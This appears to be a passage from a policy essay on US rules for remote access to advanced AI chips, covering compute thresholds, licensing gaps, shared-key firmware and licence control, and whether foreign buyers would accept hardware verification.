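National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how it works. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau, Russia or one of 20 other countries. Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second,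 multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

2,000 × 8 = 16,000

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same equivalent. That much computing power is enough for serious work but far less than a frontier training cluster has. Data centres that share computing resources or workloads count together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting one training run between two linked sites. A customer might stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies and using them for separate jobs.

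The rule also covers chips delivered earlier. A foreign data centre needs permission from the US government to start using them for a restricted rental. Data centres that already had such customers were given 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Legally, this resembles an operating licence, since the owner needs continuing permission to use the chip in a certain way, except that the chip keeps working if the owner ignores the law.

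Enforcement depends on records of who the customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also applies when the rented chips train models for restricted companies, which a standard attestation report would not reveal. If rental records listed the public keys of the chips assigned to each customer, an auditor could use device identities to check that the chips existed and that the provider had not assigned them to two customers at once. The auditor would still need company records to find out who owned each customer.

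The new licence requirement for five countries leaves a similar gap. American companies can avoid the requirement by filing monthly reports. According to National Law Review's summary, these reports give the model, quantity, destination and users of the chips, but not their serial numbers or public keys. If 5,000 GPUs went to Brazil, the department would know about the shipment but would have no list that an inspector could use to identify the chips.

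The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule appears to extend the department's authority from chip exports to services that use the chips, even when the provider is a foreign company. The department had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. One of the measures attached to the defence bill also covers remote access, and if that measure passes, the rule may have a firmer legal basis.

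### Sharing control

Several proposals would reduce a buyer's dependence on one company or government. The simplest is to use an open design, such as Caliptra or OpenTitan, for the part of the chip that holds the keys. Engineers in China or Brazil can read these designs without the US government's permission, but the buyer still has to trust the factory and the closed parts of the chip.

Using several verifiers protects an owner against false results. A chip could send the same evidence to an American laboratory, a laboratory in the buyer's country and a third elsewhere. If one rejected a chip that the other two accepted, the disagreement would be a reason to investigate. This works only if each laboratory compiles its own expected values instead of downloading Nvidia's. Each extra verifier also learns which firmware the chips run.

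Licences from several governments go further, because they divide the power to stop a chip. One method divides the private key so that no government holds all of it. In the toy signature scheme from the first section, the private key was 7 and the hash 5, which gave the signature 14. Suppose one government holds the number 12 and another holds 15. Each raises 5 to the power of its own number and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

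First government: 5¹² leaves 25.

Second government: 5¹⁵ leaves 23.

Together: 25 × 23 = 575, which leaves 14.

The result is the original signature because 12 + 15 = 27, which leaves 7 after division by 20, and 20 is the number an attacker could compute from the factors of 33. The chip checks the signature with the same public key as before, whether or not two governments made it. In a real scheme, neither government could work out the full key from its own share. But they would have to generate the shares jointly, since anyone who created the key first and then divided it could have kept a copy.

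Other schemes need only some of the holders to sign, like the three-of-five approval of firmware updates described earlier. The number of approvals needed determines who can abuse the system:

| Approvals needed, out of five | Holders needed to issue an improper licence | Holders needed to block a proper one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to six, so no setting gives the best protection against both dangers. A government worried about secret training would want to require more approvals, while a buyer worried about being cut off would want fewer. The buyer would also care who the five holders were. If three were close American allies, a three-of-five rule might do very little to protect the buyer from Washington.

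Divided licensing also achieves little if one company can still sign firmware alone. The same governments would have to share control of firmware updates, or the licence check would have to be built into circuits that firmware can't change. Sharing control of updates would slow urgent security fixes, since several governments would have to review each one.

A rival government whose country buys the chips could inspect the hardware itself. It could pick chips at random from a delivery, take some apart and use the rest, so the supplier couldn't know in advance which ones to leave clean. If every chip contained a hidden circuit, a laboratory able to recognise it would need to examine only one. If just 1% contained it, a random sample of 100 would miss it about 37% of the time, and the laboratory would need about 300 chips to cut that to 5%. At $30,000 a chip, 300 would cost $9 million, which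 a large state could afford.

Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle than cost. Inspectors would need detailed plans of the chip to recognise a hidden circuit, but those plans are among Nvidia's most valuable secrets, and US export policy tries to keep them from China. Petrie and colleagues propose a small, separate governance processor with an open design. This would require less disclosure, but inspectors would still have to check its connection to the closed accelerator.

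### Whether a distrustful buyer would accept

The current American proposals offer China very little. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, and according to Eastland it has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced GPU it had permission to ship there. A Chinese company can't get better chips by agreeing to a location check, because the check is meant to keep those chips out of China. China also wouldn't learn anything about American data centres, since the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States. While these conditions hold, open designs and shared keys would not give China a reason to accept the proposals.

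Under a treaty that limited both the United States and China, China would accept checks on its own chips in return for evidence about American ones, so it would have as much reason as the United States to want the checks to work. No such treaty is under negotiation, but China would probably insist on a share of the licensing and firmware keys, its own verifier and the right to take sample chips apart. It might also prefer to put an agreed governance component on Chinese accelerators instead of relying on American ones.

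Countries such as Malaysia and Brazil can still buy leading GPUs, although many buyers there now need licences. They could reasonably accept location reports in return for faster approvals. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department recommend where it could relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but would not oblige it to relax any. A careful buyer would want faster approvals guaranteed in writing, along with a second verifier and a limit on how long anyone keeps the data. Malaysia may soon have its own records to compare with American ones. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

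The same buyer would have good reason to refuse an operating licence that only Washington could renew. A report can embarrass the buyer or lose it the next shipment, but an expired licence could halt work overnight at hospitals and banks that use the chips. Shared control would reduce that danger if enough of the key holders were independent of the United States. It would also give the United States less control over the chips, and Congress has shown no sign of wanting that.
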